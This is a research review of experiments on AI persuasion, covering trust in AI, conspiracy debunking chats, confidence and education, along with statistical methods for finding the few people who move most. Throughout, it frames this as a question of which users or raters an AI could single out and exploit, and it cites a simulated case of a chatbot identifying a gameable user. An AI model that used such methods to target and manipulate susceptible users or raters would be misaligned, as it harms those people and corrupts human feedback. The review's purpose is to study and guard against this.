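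Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more willing to trust it, while using it exposes them to its mistakes. This is plausible, but their results suggest a simpler explanation. Among the people who saw the foods as risky, those with more AI experience began with more favourable attitudes, and those with more AI knowledge began with less favourable ones. Each trait's relationship with the later change in attitude was about a third as large as its relationship with the starting attitude, and in the opposite direction. This would happen if everyone moved about a third of the way towards the same point, because people who began further away would move further. In that case, AI knowledge and experience might have nothing to do with how persuadable people are.

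The result for knowledge is also statistically fragile, because its p-value was 0.042 and it was one of nine tests of whether knowledge, experience or trust in science was related to the change in attitude. The result for experience is firmer (p = 0.007 among the people who saw the foods as risky, and below 0.001 in the full sample). If it holds elsewhere, a system that assumed heavy users are more trusting, and therefore easier to persuade, would pick the wrong people.

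### Trust as a cause or a companion

A system can use trust to target people even if trust doesn't cause persuasion. In the simulated therapy experiments, a taste for red objects was enough to identify a gameable user. But whether trust is a cause matters for protecting people. If trust makes people easier to persuade, then making them more cautious would protect them, and a chatbot could make its users easier to persuade by first winning their trust. If trust only accompanies some other trait, such as youth or a readiness to agree, neither would work.

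Evidence that trust plays a causal role comes from experiments that change how the AI appears to people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), chatbots tried to correct people's economic misconceptions, and they were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared AI and human advisers who had either been helpful in earlier rounds or not. A helpful record made the AI more persuasive, but not the human advisers. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94 per cent knew it was an AI, so participants apparently judged the AI by its record in a way they did not judge people.

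Both experiments changed something narrower than general trust in AI. People can reasonably give more weight to an adviser who has been right before, or less to one with a political agenda, whatever they think of chatbots in general. Knowing a message's source also doesn't always matter. In the study of authorship labels, telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it significantly less persuasive.

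In other experiments, groups differed in persuasion but not in trust. Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both the tutorial group and the video group in Fan and colleagues' experiment, so a difference in trust cannot explain why the tutorial group complied less often. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot warmer, or fitting its replies to the user's context, affected persuasion but not trust. These results show that factors other than trust can affect persuasion, but they don't rule out an effect of trust, because neither experiment produced a difference in trust between its groups.

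*Personalized to Persuade* also suggests why studies of trust disagree. It separates trust in the chatbot's competence from emotional trust. People with more trust in its competence were persuaded more (p = 0.030), while people with more emotional trust were persuaded less (p = 0.015). A single question about whether someone trusts AI, like the one Fan and colleagues asked, would mix the two, so their effects could partly cancel out. These opposite signs need the same caution as those for AI knowledge and experience, because a model that includes two closely related ratings can give them opposite signs even if each would have the same sign on its own.

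The election experiments could provide a more direct test. If trust works by making people accept what the AI presents as fact, it should matter less when the AI offers no facts. Lin and colleagues ran conversations without facts in Canada and Poland, but left them out of their causal forests. Comparing trusting and distrustful people in conversations with and without facts would show whether the link with trust depends on factual claims, although it would need a larger sample than either country's.

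The result on helpful track records raises the possibility that how easily a chatbot can persuade someone depends partly on whether it has helped them before. None of these studies could examine this. Someone who is hard to persuade in a first conversation could become easier to persuade after months of good advice on recipes and spreadsheets. A questionnaire about trust in AI, given before a single chat with an unfamiliar system, would not identify them.

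## Do education, prior certainty and reflective thinking predict who is persuaded?

People who are sure of an answer usually change their views less, but many still change them a lot. Experiments on education have found no consistent difference, and careful thinkers are persuaded more in some results and less in others. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common assumption that education, firm opinions and careful thinking protect against persuasion. If these traits did protect people, a system could single out users who lack them, just as it might single out users who trust AI.

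### Firm believers in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of how prior certainty affects persuasion, because believers have a reputation for dismissing evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The model summarized each theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people who answered at least 50. Some then had a three-round chat in which GPT-4 Turbo, given their rating and reasons, argued against the theory. Others chatted about a neutral topic, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

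In the first of two studies, the debunking chat lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In both studies, belief in the debunking group fell by about 20 per cent from its initial level. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first study after ten days and again after two months, the effect had not faded.

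The first study also gives a rough idea of how unevenly people moved. After the debunking chat, 27.4 per cent of participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2.4 per cent after a neutral chat. The debunking group started at 83.6 on average and fell by about 18 points. If everyone had fallen by exactly that much, only people who started below 68 would have ended below 50. For 27 per cent of the group to have started that low, the rest would have had to start at about 90 or higher on average. That is possible, but it is more likely that some people fell much further than 18 points and others much less.

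Costello and colleagues describe the relationship between initial belief and the chat's effect as U-shaped. In the second study, participants rated how important the theory was to their view of the world, and the chat had less effect on people who considered it more important. Among those who gave the highest answer, it lowered belief by 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average for that study. Importance may be closer than certainty to what people mean by an entrenched belief, since someone can be certain that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone without caring much about it. But neither initial belief nor importance predicts much. Letting the effect vary with either one raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained by 0.3 percentage points or less.

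To measure general belief in conspiracy theories, the first study also asked participants to rate 15 popular theories before the chat, from faked moon landings to a plot against Princess Diana. The chat's effect did not differ significantly with their average rating. Among the tenth of people with the highest averages, it lowered belief by 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). A causal forest gave a higher median estimate, 15.4 points, for the top 5 per cent, who were much the same people. A forest bases each estimate partly on similar people outside the group, which may have pulled this one towards the overall average. The chat therefore lowered belief even among the most conspiratorial people, but the drop may have been anywhere from about half as large as everyone else's to almost as large.

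The estimated effects for different kinds of people ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points. Trust in AI and trust in institutions were the only traits consistently associated with larger effects. This is better evidence of a link between trust and persuasion than the Italian study of weekly chats, which had no comparison group. The estimates also contradict that study's claim that AI persuades only susceptible people, since they ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points even among people with minimal trust in AI.

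### Questions instead of facts

A chatbot that offers no evidence may have less effect on firm believers. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot based on street epistemology, in which a questioner asks people how they came to believe something without arguing with them. They surveyed 2,036 Americans and chose for each a conspiracy theory that the person had rated at least 6 out of 10, as close to 8 as possible. Some participants discussed their reasons and doubts with the chatbot, while others wrote down either their reasons or their doubts. A separate group wrote about their doubts over an ordinary claim about food, such as the benefits of spicy dishes.

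Belief fell significantly in all four groups, with no significant differences between them. But no method had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or on people who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues had expected people who valued accuracy to be more willing to revise their beliefs. They suspect that the question actually measured how sure people were of being right.

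One explanation for the contrast with Costello and colleagues is that firm believers have few doubts for a questioner to bring out, but can still learn facts they did not know. However, the street epistemology study had no group that rated the same belief twice without a conversation, so regression to the mean could explain its results. A rating of 8 is unusually high for someone who rarely believes conspiracy theories, so her next rating will probably be lower whatever she does in between, but it is normal for someone who believes most of them. Ratings would then fall among the less conspiratorial participants and stay the same among the most conspiratorial, even if the conversations had no effect.

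*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a later experiment that did have comparison groups. It studied 1,224 American adults in January 2025, all of whom believed at least one such theory. A debunking chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than a brief notice that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. People who merely wanted to please the researchers would have had the same reason to lower their rating after the notice, so the chat's advantage over the notice probably reflects its arguments. Rabb and colleagues also cite a 2025 follow-up to the original work, which found that the facts in the replies account for most of the effect.

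The debunking chat had less effect on the 104 people with the strongest overall belief in antisemitic theories, and on people who viewed Jews less favourably. Yet people with unfavourable views changed the most on another measure, their rating of Jews. Among the 266 who rated Jews below 50 out of 100 at the start, the chat raised the rating by 7.3 points compared with the control chat. Across all participants, the gain was 0.95 points and not significant. People who already held favourable views had less room to improve.

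### Certainty at the end of a scale

People who are already certain to vote can seem immune to persuasion only because their answers are at the top of the scale, as the American turnout figures from Lin and colleagues showed. Less certain voters also moved more in Canada and Poland. After a chat with an AI that supported their candidate, Canadian supporters of Pierre Poilievre who started below the median likelihood of 99 per cent raised their stated likelihood of voting by 5.6 points, while those above it did not change significantly. In Poland, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski who started below 100 raised theirs by 8.3 points, and those at 100 did not change. These are before-and-after changes, so they include regression to the mean.

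The conspiracy experiments do not have this problem, because the chatbot was trying to lower people's ratings, and someone who rates a theory at 100 has the whole scale to move down. So to learn whether certainty protects people from persuasion, researchers have to argue against beliefs those people are certain of.

In their smaller experiment, on the Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues had strong opponents talk to an AI that argued for the measure and strong supporters talk to one that argued against it. They compared each group with a control group. For people without extreme views, they compared an AI arguing for the measure with one arguing against it.

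| Initial view | People | Comparison | Difference in support (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | AI arguing for, against a control | 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | AI arguing against, against a control | 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9) |
| Not extreme | 193 | AI arguing for, against AI arguing against | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |

The 22.7 points combine the effects of two opposing persuaders, so they don't show that undecided people are easier to move. The average for each persuader was about 11 points, which is less than the strong opponents moved and more than the strong supporters did. When the researchers asked about legalizing psychedelics in general instead of about the vote, opponents moved 17.2 points and supporters 5.1. The combined figure for the middle group was 16.1, or about 8 for each persuader.

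The gap between opponents and supporters is about 9 points, close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Even if it is real, certainty cannot explain it, because both groups held strong views. The AI may have had better arguments for legalization than against it, or opponents may have known less about the measure.

### Confidence in a single answer

Opinion questions about drugs or elections have no correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a confident person should have changed their view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* avoided this problem by using 30 questions with known answers, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In its first three experiments, psychology students chose one of two answers to each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which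 had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

In the last conversation of each of the first two experiments, the assistant always disagreed with the student about a question the student had been very unsure of (average confidence was 21 to 23 per cent). In the first experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 79 per cent switched to the assistant's answer. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. In the second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and 89 per cent switched even when the assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

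The third experiment gave the assistant a much harder task. It argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. After a conversation, 42 per cent of students switched, compared with 17 per cent when the assistant stated the wrong answer without discussion.

In the first two experiments, more confident students were also less likely to switch. Each additional 10 points of confidence went with about 11 per cent lower odds of switching in the first and 24 per cent lower odds in the second. Because the questions differed as well as the confidence levels, part of the relationship may reflect how easy each question was to argue about.

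Confident students resisted persuasion better when they were right. In their first conversation, which was always about a question they felt sure of, students who disagreed with the assistant switched 84 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it argued for the truth, and 57 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. When they were unsure, they switched to false answers about as often as to true ones. Confidence therefore seems to help mainly when a person has some knowledge to check an argument against.

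Each student was sure of some answers and unsure of others, so a system looking for people with weak convictions wouldn't need to find an unusual kind of person. It could mislead almost anybody on the questions she knows least about, which are often the ones people bring to a chatbot. Low confidence is thus a poor way to pick out a few gameable raters, because most raters would show it at some point. It may be a better sign of when a misleading answer would go unnoticed.

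### Education

Costello and colleagues provide the most direct test of education. They entered it into a single analysis with more than ten other traits, including age, political views, religiosity and familiarity with AI, and found that it did not consistently change the size of the effect. But judging by the uncertainty in the two average effects, their studies could easily have missed a gap of 3 or 4 points between the more and less educated halves of participants, compared with an overall effect of about 14 points. They also excluded people whose answers to an opening writing task were incoherent, which may have removed some of the least educated.

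Other AI experiments included education but did not show that it mattered. Lin and colleagues used it in their causal forests but reported no separate estimate for it. In the Italian study, education predicted reported opinion change less well than trust did.

Several other studies provide less evidence about education than they seem to. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether education changed the effect of their authorship labels, not of the messages. Meyer and colleagues adjusted their estimates for education but did not check whether it changed the effect. The first three rounds of the experiments with wrong assistants recruited students, so the participants had similar educations. In the Chinese study of genetically modified foods, too few participants lacked a college education for a useful comparison.

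The lack of a clear pattern fits Coppock's finding that people with more and less education respond similarly to ordinary political arguments. Education may also have opposing effects. Educated people may know more counterarguments, which would make them harder to persuade, but they may also find it easier to follow the dense, factual arguments that chatbots rely on heavily. Knowledge of the particular issue is a more promising predictor. It was one of two traits that predicted how far AI outdid human persuaders in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and it would also explain why confident students resisted false answers better than true ones.

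Education would be a poor cue for singling out a few raters who can be gamed anyway, because lacking a degree, like having high trust in AI, is too common.

### Two measures of reflective thinking

Psychologists measure reflective thinking in at least two ways, and the results need not agree. The cognitive reflection test measures whether a person resists a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking, and someone who enjoys it may still answer 10 cents.

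The AI experiments that report results on reflective thinking measured it with questionnaires, which show how people describe their thinking, not how well they avoid tempting mistakes. In the experiments where the assistant was wrong, people who scored high on need for cognition resisted persuasion best, but in the Italian study, people with a higher need for cognition reported more opinion change.

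The wrong-assistant experiments recorded whether people changed their answer, whereas the Italian study asked people how much the conversation had changed their views. People who enjoy thinking may be more likely to notice small changes in their opinions, or to want to report them. The wrong-assistant experiments are stronger on this point because they didn't rely on self-reports.

The exit survey included the Susceptibility-to-Persuasion scale, a questionnaire about how easily a person is influenced, which participants filled in after all five conversations. By then, some had just learned that they had accepted several false answers, which could have changed how they described themselves. The scale is therefore not a moderator in the strict sense.

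In their first study, Costello and colleagues also measured intellectual humility (roughly, a readiness to admit that one may be wrong) and actively open-minded thinking (the habit of seeking out evidence against one's own views). The causal forest for that study ranked age, trust in AI and general belief in conspiracy theories as the most important traits. The researchers do not name either habit of thought among the traits that mattered, though one might expect both to make a believer easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory.

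### Sound and unsound arguments

If reflective thinking makes people better at judging arguments, it could increase persuasion in one experiment and reduce it in another. Reflective people would be persuaded more than others by sound arguments and less by unsound ones.

The account of belief as Bayesian reasoning can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a sound argument should multiply the odds of a claim by 4, and an unsound one should leave them unchanged. A reflective person judges arguments fairly well and multiplies the odds by 3.5 for the sound argument and 1.2 for the unsound one. A less reflective person cannot tell them apart and multiplies by 2 both times. If both people start at 50 per cent, they end up here:

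| | After the sound argument | After the unsound argument | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective person | 78 per cent | 55 per cent | 16 points |
| Less reflective person | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 17 points |

Reflective people would seem easier to persuade in an experiment that used only sound arguments, and harder to persuade in one that used only unsound arguments. With an even mix, there would be almost no difference, and researchers might conclude that reflection doesn't matter. The same could be true of education or knowledge.

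The conspiracy experiments mostly tested sound arguments. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The quality of the case also seemed to matter. In the second study, a language model rated how plausible each participant's theory was. Compared with the control group, belief in the least plausible theories fell by 16.3 points, while belief in the second most plausible group fell by 5.5 points, which was not significant. The chat also did not significantly change belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. But very few participants had named one, and the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

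These results fit the idea that people respond to the strength of an argument, but Costello and colleagues didn't report whether reflective people did so more than others. The wrong-assistant experiments come closer to testing this, since the assistant argued for both true and false answers. In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a false answer in the last conversation, so resisting it was a sign of good judgement. In the first two, it argued for a true answer in half of the last conversations, and a person who resisted those arguments would have stayed wrong. If people who enjoy thinking resisted true and false arguments equally, they were more stubborn than others rather than better at judging.

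Encouraging people to reflect doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. In the street epistemology study, after people wrote down their doubts, their belief in ordinary claims about food fell about as much as their belief in conspiracy theories. Reflection may have made people less sure of whatever they were thinking about, but the study had no control group, so regression to the mean could also explain the result.

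An experiment could separate judgement from stubbornness by first giving participants the cognitive reflection test and a questionnaire on need for cognition. A chatbot would then argue for either a true or a false claim, chosen at random for each participant. Reflection would count as protection if people with high scores moved less towards the false claims but no less towards the true ones. The results for false claims would be the most relevant to which raters an AI could exploit.

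## Can the studies see the people who move most?

Education, prior certainty and trust in AI only weakly predict how far AI shifts someone's views. Either hardly anyone shifts much further than the rest, or some people do and questionnaires miss what sets them apart. An experiment can provide some evidence about which is true without measuring any traits, because a few people shifting a long way would change the distribution of answers as well as the average. Researchers' ability to detect that change depends on the outcome they choose, the number of participants and what they asked before the chat.

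### The range of people an average allows

Suppose an experiment ends with a yes/no question about a policy, and 46 per cent of the comparison group say yes, compared with 50 per cent of the people who talked to the AI. The average effect is 4 percentage points, but the AI may have turned a much larger share of people from no to yes, since it may also have turned others from yes to no.

Write p for the share who would say yes with the AI, q for the share who would say yes without it, and t for the share who would say yes either way. The persuaded share is then p − t. Nobody can observe t, but it has limits, which *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives as

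max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q)

With p = 0.50 and q = 0.46, t lies between 0 and 0.46, so the AI persuaded somewhere between 4 and 50 per cent of people. The two extremes look like this:

| | Fewest persuaded | Most persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Yes either way | 46 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Turned from no to yes | 4 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Turned from yes to no | 0 per cent | 46 per cent |
| No either way | 50 per cent | 4 per cent |

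Both columns give 46 per cent support without the AI and 50 per cent with it, so a larger sample wouldn't help anyone choose between them. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that random assignment doesn't help either, because it provides no information about how a person's answer with the AI relates to the answer they would have given without it. The same paper notes that only extreme cases reach the limits of what the averages allow. The right-hand column is absurd because it requires the AI to put off everyone who would otherwise have supported the policy. A split of 14 per cent persuaded and 10 per cent put off is more plausible, and it fits the two averages just as well.

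If nobody moves away from the AI's position, the persuaded share is exactly 4 per cent. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response, and *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) notes that studies of welfare programmes and medical treatments often rely on it. Coppock found no backlash, which gives the assumption some support, but only for group averages.

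The range is much narrower if researchers also ask the question before the chat. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people support the policy beforehand. Of these, 440 would still support it without the AI and 450 with it. Of the 500 opponents, 20 would switch to supporting it without the AI and 50 with it. The totals are again 460 without the AI and 500 with it. Applying the formula to each group separately shows that the AI persuaded between 10 and 60 of the initial supporters, who would otherwise have switched to opposing the policy, and between 30 and 50 of the initial opponents. That is 40 to 110 of the 1,000 people, so the upper limit falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent.

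The range is also narrow when the outcome hardly ever happens without the AI. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, 27.4 per cent of people rated their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, after the debunking chat, compared with 2.4 per cent after a neutral one. By the same formula, and ignoring sampling error, between 25.0 and 27.4 per cent of people fell below the midpoint because of the debunking chat. This is the firmest figure about individuals that I can get from any of the AI experiments, but it counts a drop from 55 to 45 the same as a drop from 95 to 5.

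### How many people could have moved 40 points

Limits also exist for answers on a scale. Researchers often call them Makarov bounds, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) modifies the version that Fan and Park published in 2010. Let F₁(y) be the share of the AI group who answer y or lower, and F₀(y) the same share in the comparison group. For any y, the share of people who moved by less than 40 points is at least

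F₁(y) − F₀(y − 40)

and the best limit comes from the y that makes this difference largest.

Suppose answers in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, and average 54 with the AI and 50 without it. About 72.6 per cent of the AI group answer 72 or lower, and about 27.4 per cent of the comparison group answer 32 or lower. So at least 45 per cent of people would answer 72 or lower with the AI and above 32 without it, which is a rise of less than 40 points. Up to 55 per cent could have moved up by 40 points or more. That share could also be zero, because everyone might have moved by exactly 4.

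People's earlier answers also help here. If the final answers of people who gave the same first answer have a standard deviation of only 10, at most 7 per cent of those people could have moved 40 points. That rules out a large group who moved that far, but not a group of 2 per cent.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) explains that researchers can get a single answer instead of a range by assuming rank invariance, which means that the treatment leaves people in the same order. The person with the tenth-highest answer without the AI would also have the tenth-highest with it, so matching the two groups by rank gives the distribution of individual effects. This assumption can affect the result more than the data do. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates how many pawnshop borrowers would pay less if they had to follow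 a repayment schedule. The range shows only that at least 28 per cent would, whereas assuming rank invariance gives about 90 per cent.

Rank invariance assumes that persuasion leaves everyone's rank unchanged, which rules out the people who move most. Someone who goes from 30 to 70 while others stay put overtakes everyone in between.

### Extra spread as a sign of a tail

A simpler check is to compare how spread out the two groups' answers are. If 2 per cent of people move 40 points and nobody else moves, the average effect is only 0.8 points, but the individual effects have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 40², or about 31. The variance of the AI group's answers is

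Var(Yᵢ(1)) = Var(Yᵢ(0)) + Var(τᵢ) + 2 Cov(Yᵢ(0), τᵢ)

The last term is zero if the people who move would otherwise have answered much like everyone else. With a standard deviation of 30 in the comparison group, the variance then rises from 900 to about 931.

That is a small change to detect. If answers follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 31.4 / [ln(V₁ / V₀)]²

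where V₁ and V₀ are the variances with and without the AI. This gives an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. For 931 against 900, n is about 27,000.

The number drops sharply when researchers use each person's first answer to predict the last one and compare only the leftover variation. Lin and colleagues' regression tables imply a leftover standard deviation of about 10.5 points for candidate preference in the American experiment and about 17 in the Canadian one. Americans had mostly made up their minds about Harris and Trump, so their first answers predicted their last ones closely.

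| Leftover standard deviation | Variance without the AI | Variance with the AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (no earlier answers) | 900 | 931 | about 27,000 |
| 17 | 289 | 320 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 131 | about 420 |

The last figure is too low because the 2 per cent who moved would make the AI group's answers less bell-shaped. Allowing for this raises it to about 700. Even without those people, real answers probably don't follow a bell curve, since most people barely change between two ratings and a few change a lot. If so, the check might need a couple of thousand people per group.

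Without earlier answers, the check can also miss the people who matter most. Suppose the 2 per cent would have averaged 30 without the AI, everyone else averages 50, and the AI moves the 2 per cent to 70. They go from 20 points below the others to 20 points above. The covariance term cancels the extra 31, so the variance stays at 900 however many people take part. Comparing each person with others who gave the same first answer largely avoids this problem.

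A rise in variance would not prove that there is a tail. The variance would also rise by 31 if the AI's effect varied a little from person to person, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the far end of the distribution. With a leftover standard deviation of 10, about 18 people in 1,000 would finish at least 30 points above their predicted answer if there were a 2 per cent tail, compared with about 5 if the extra variation were spread over everybody, and 1 or 2 without the AI.

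The election experiments can't be used for this check, even where they are large enough. The check needs a group that no one tried to persuade, and these experiments mostly compared two opposing chatbots. If each chatbot changed a few people's answers a lot, the answers would spread out in both groups, and the two variances could be equal.

### People who would have changed anyway

Many of the people whose answers changed most between the two ratings would have changed them without the AI, so a list of them without statistical analysis doesn't show who is persuadable.

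Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 people move 40 points because of the chat, and that the leftover standard deviation is 17, as in Canada. About 52 people would finish at least 30 points above their predicted answer, but the chat would have moved only about 14 of them. The other 38 would have misread the question, changed their minds while typing or happened to give an unusually low first answer. A researcher who studied the traits of those 52 people would mostly be studying people whose answers changed for reasons other than the chat.

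A control group can correct the count. In a control group of 1,000, about 39 people would finish that far above their predicted answer without any persuasion. Subtracting them from the 52 who do so after the chat leaves 13 or 14. If the leftover standard deviation were 10, the counts would be 18 with the chat and 1 without it, so nearly everyone that far above their predicted answer would be there because of the chat. But the control group doesn't identify which of the 52 people the chat moved.

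The same problem affects people and models that learn from individual conversations, because one listener's shift is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, which was not significant (p = 0.23). One likely reason is that a conversation can look persuasive because of who was listening, or by chance. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each listener's attitude had shifted in their earlier conversations. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, the debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive, which was also not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Other explanations are possible in both cases.

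A system that trains on ratings has less of this noise if it talks with the same user many times, because chance differences average out.

### Why subgroups need so many people

Comparing subgroups looks more promising than trying to identify individuals, but it requires large samples. With N people split evenly between the AI and a comparison group, and a residual standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The effect within half of the sample is estimated from only N/2 people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one half's effect from the other's multiplies the error by √2 again, which gives 4σ/√N.

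The estimated difference in effect between two equally sized subgroups has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably requires cutting its standard error to a quarter. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the study needs 16 times as many people. This calculation assumes that both subgroups have the same spread of outcomes, and an uneven split needs an even larger sample.

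If outcomes vary as much as they did in the Canadian study, about 90 people would be enough to detect an average effect of 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between two halves of the sample would take about 1,450 people, nearly twice as many as the Canadian causal forest analysis included.

A tail is even harder to find by comparing people on a common trait. Suppose 2 per cent of people move 40 points and all of them are in the half of the sample that trusts AI more. The trusting half then moves 1.6 points on average and the other half not at all. With as much scatter as in the Canadian data, detecting that difference would take about 14,000 people, even though everyone who moved was in the trusting half.

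Causal forests are subject to the same arithmetic, and they can only find differences along traits the questionnaire measured. If the most movable people are those who slept badly, or who had never thought about the issue before, a forest without those questions will show little variation, which is accurate for the groups it can form. In their published plots of the election forests, Lin and colleagues show how the effect changes with each trait while holding every other trait at its median. The curves therefore describe people who are typical in all other respects. People who are young, trusting and uninterested in politics all at once could respond quite differently without the curves showing it.

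The 2026 experiments were large enough to measure some subgroup differences, though these were differences in the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 8.7 points among people near the bottom quarter of initial agreement and 3.7 among those near the top quarter. For knowledge of the issue, the leads were 7.0 and 5.4. Across subgroups based on 14 traits, the lead ranged from 3.3 to 10.0 points. These differences of a few points between large groups are in line with what Coppock would expect, but they don't show whether a handful of people in each group moved 40 points.

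### Whether the same people move each time

Repeated conversations with the same person can avoid many of these problems. If her views shift a lot on rail fares, then on housing, then on taxes, chance probably isn't the reason, and researchers don't need a theory about which trait makes her persuadable.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues contain this kind of data. They cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three studies on policy opinions, which account for about 16,000 of the conversations, people could come back for several sessions on different issues, and the average was about four conversations each. (In the fourth study, on donations, each person took part once.)

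But the main analysis does not test whether the same people move each time. It fits the model

final answer = first answer + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + adjustment for the individual persuader + adjustment for the individual participant

The last term lets each participant finish higher or lower than predicted, by the same amount whatever kind of conversation she had. It doesn't let the AI's effect differ between participants. Only about one conversation in nine in the first two studies was a neutral control, so a participant who is easily persuaded would get a positive adjustment, as would one who tends to give higher numbers the second time. The main article doesn't report how much these adjustments vary.

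The team did run this sort of analysis on the human persuaders. They estimated how persuasive each one was, 318 estimates in all, and none exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points. They also modelled how widely persuaders differ, and put the chance that a new one would beat the AI at less than 0.1 per cent. A similar model of the participants would estimate how much the AI's effect varies from person to person.

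Such a test could work with about 800 people, each having two AI conversations. If the same 2 per cent of people moved 40 points in every conversation and the remaining standard deviation were 17, a person's shifts in two conversations would have a correlation of about 0.1, which a sample of that size could detect. If a different 2 per cent moved each time, because everyone has a few subjects on which they are easily moved, the correlation would be near zero. The distinction matters for targeting, because a system would gain from remembering people in the first case and from noticing topics in the second. The test would also need people with more than one control conversation, to distinguish those who are persuadable from those who move the slider a lot whatever the conversation.

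Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data needed to reproduce their results, so others could attempt this. In their follow-up, 2,782 participants rated the issues again after five to ten months, and the AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The data could also help show whether everyone kept about a seventh of their shift or about one person in seven kept all of it.

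The design would hide some susceptible people, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, or ask which they thought it was. Anyone who moves mainly because they trust AI might have moved much less than they would have if they had known they were talking to a chatbot. Talk2AI's participants knew they were talking to an AI, but that study had no control group.

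### What the main studies publish

The four largest bodies of evidence on AI persuasion all report averages, and most also report some subgroup effects. They differ more in whether an outsider could check for a small group of people who are persuaded far more than average.

| Study | Group that met no persuader | Published detail beyond averages | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Effect among people who initially disagreed | Public replication materials, with two chats per person in the first study |
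| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | AI's lead over humans in 49 subgroups, and an estimate for each human persuader | Public data with repeated conversations, but only 24 transcripts |
| Lin and colleagues | Only in the ballot experiment, for people with strong views | Turnout by starting level, effects by policy issue, causal forests | Full regression tables and charts of the answers before the chat |
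| Costello and colleagues | Yes | Effects by trait, and the share who ended below the midpoint | Records for each participant, before and after the chat |

The conspiracy experiments are the easiest to check for the people whose beliefs moved most. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data with one record for each of 2,094 participants, 748 from the first study and 1,346 from the second. The records include belief before and after the conversation. In the archive's summary, the fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. The earlier analysis included slightly more people, so figures such as the 27.4 per cent who ended below the midpoint may change a little when recalculated.

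With these records, anyone can compare the whole distribution of answers in the two groups, count the people in each whose answers fell 40 points or more, and compare the leftover scatter. The sample is probably large enough to detect a 2 per cent tail only if first answers predict last answers well. A 10 per cent tail would be much easier to detect.

Privacy protections make it harder to study the people who move most. Costello and colleagues removed detailed combinations of demographic traits, because an unusual combination could identify someone. If a few people move much further than the rest, unusual combinations may be what distinguishes them. Outsiders can find out that a participant in the 2026 experiments moved a long way, but they usually can't read the conversation, because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share transcripts with third parties. The transcripts often contain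 personal data, and someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts marked with how far each person moved.

For each group, the researchers could publish how many people's answers rose or fell by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, broken down by first answer. These counts would be enough for most of the calculations above, and publishing them would take little work and protect everyone's privacy.

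### Variation between studies

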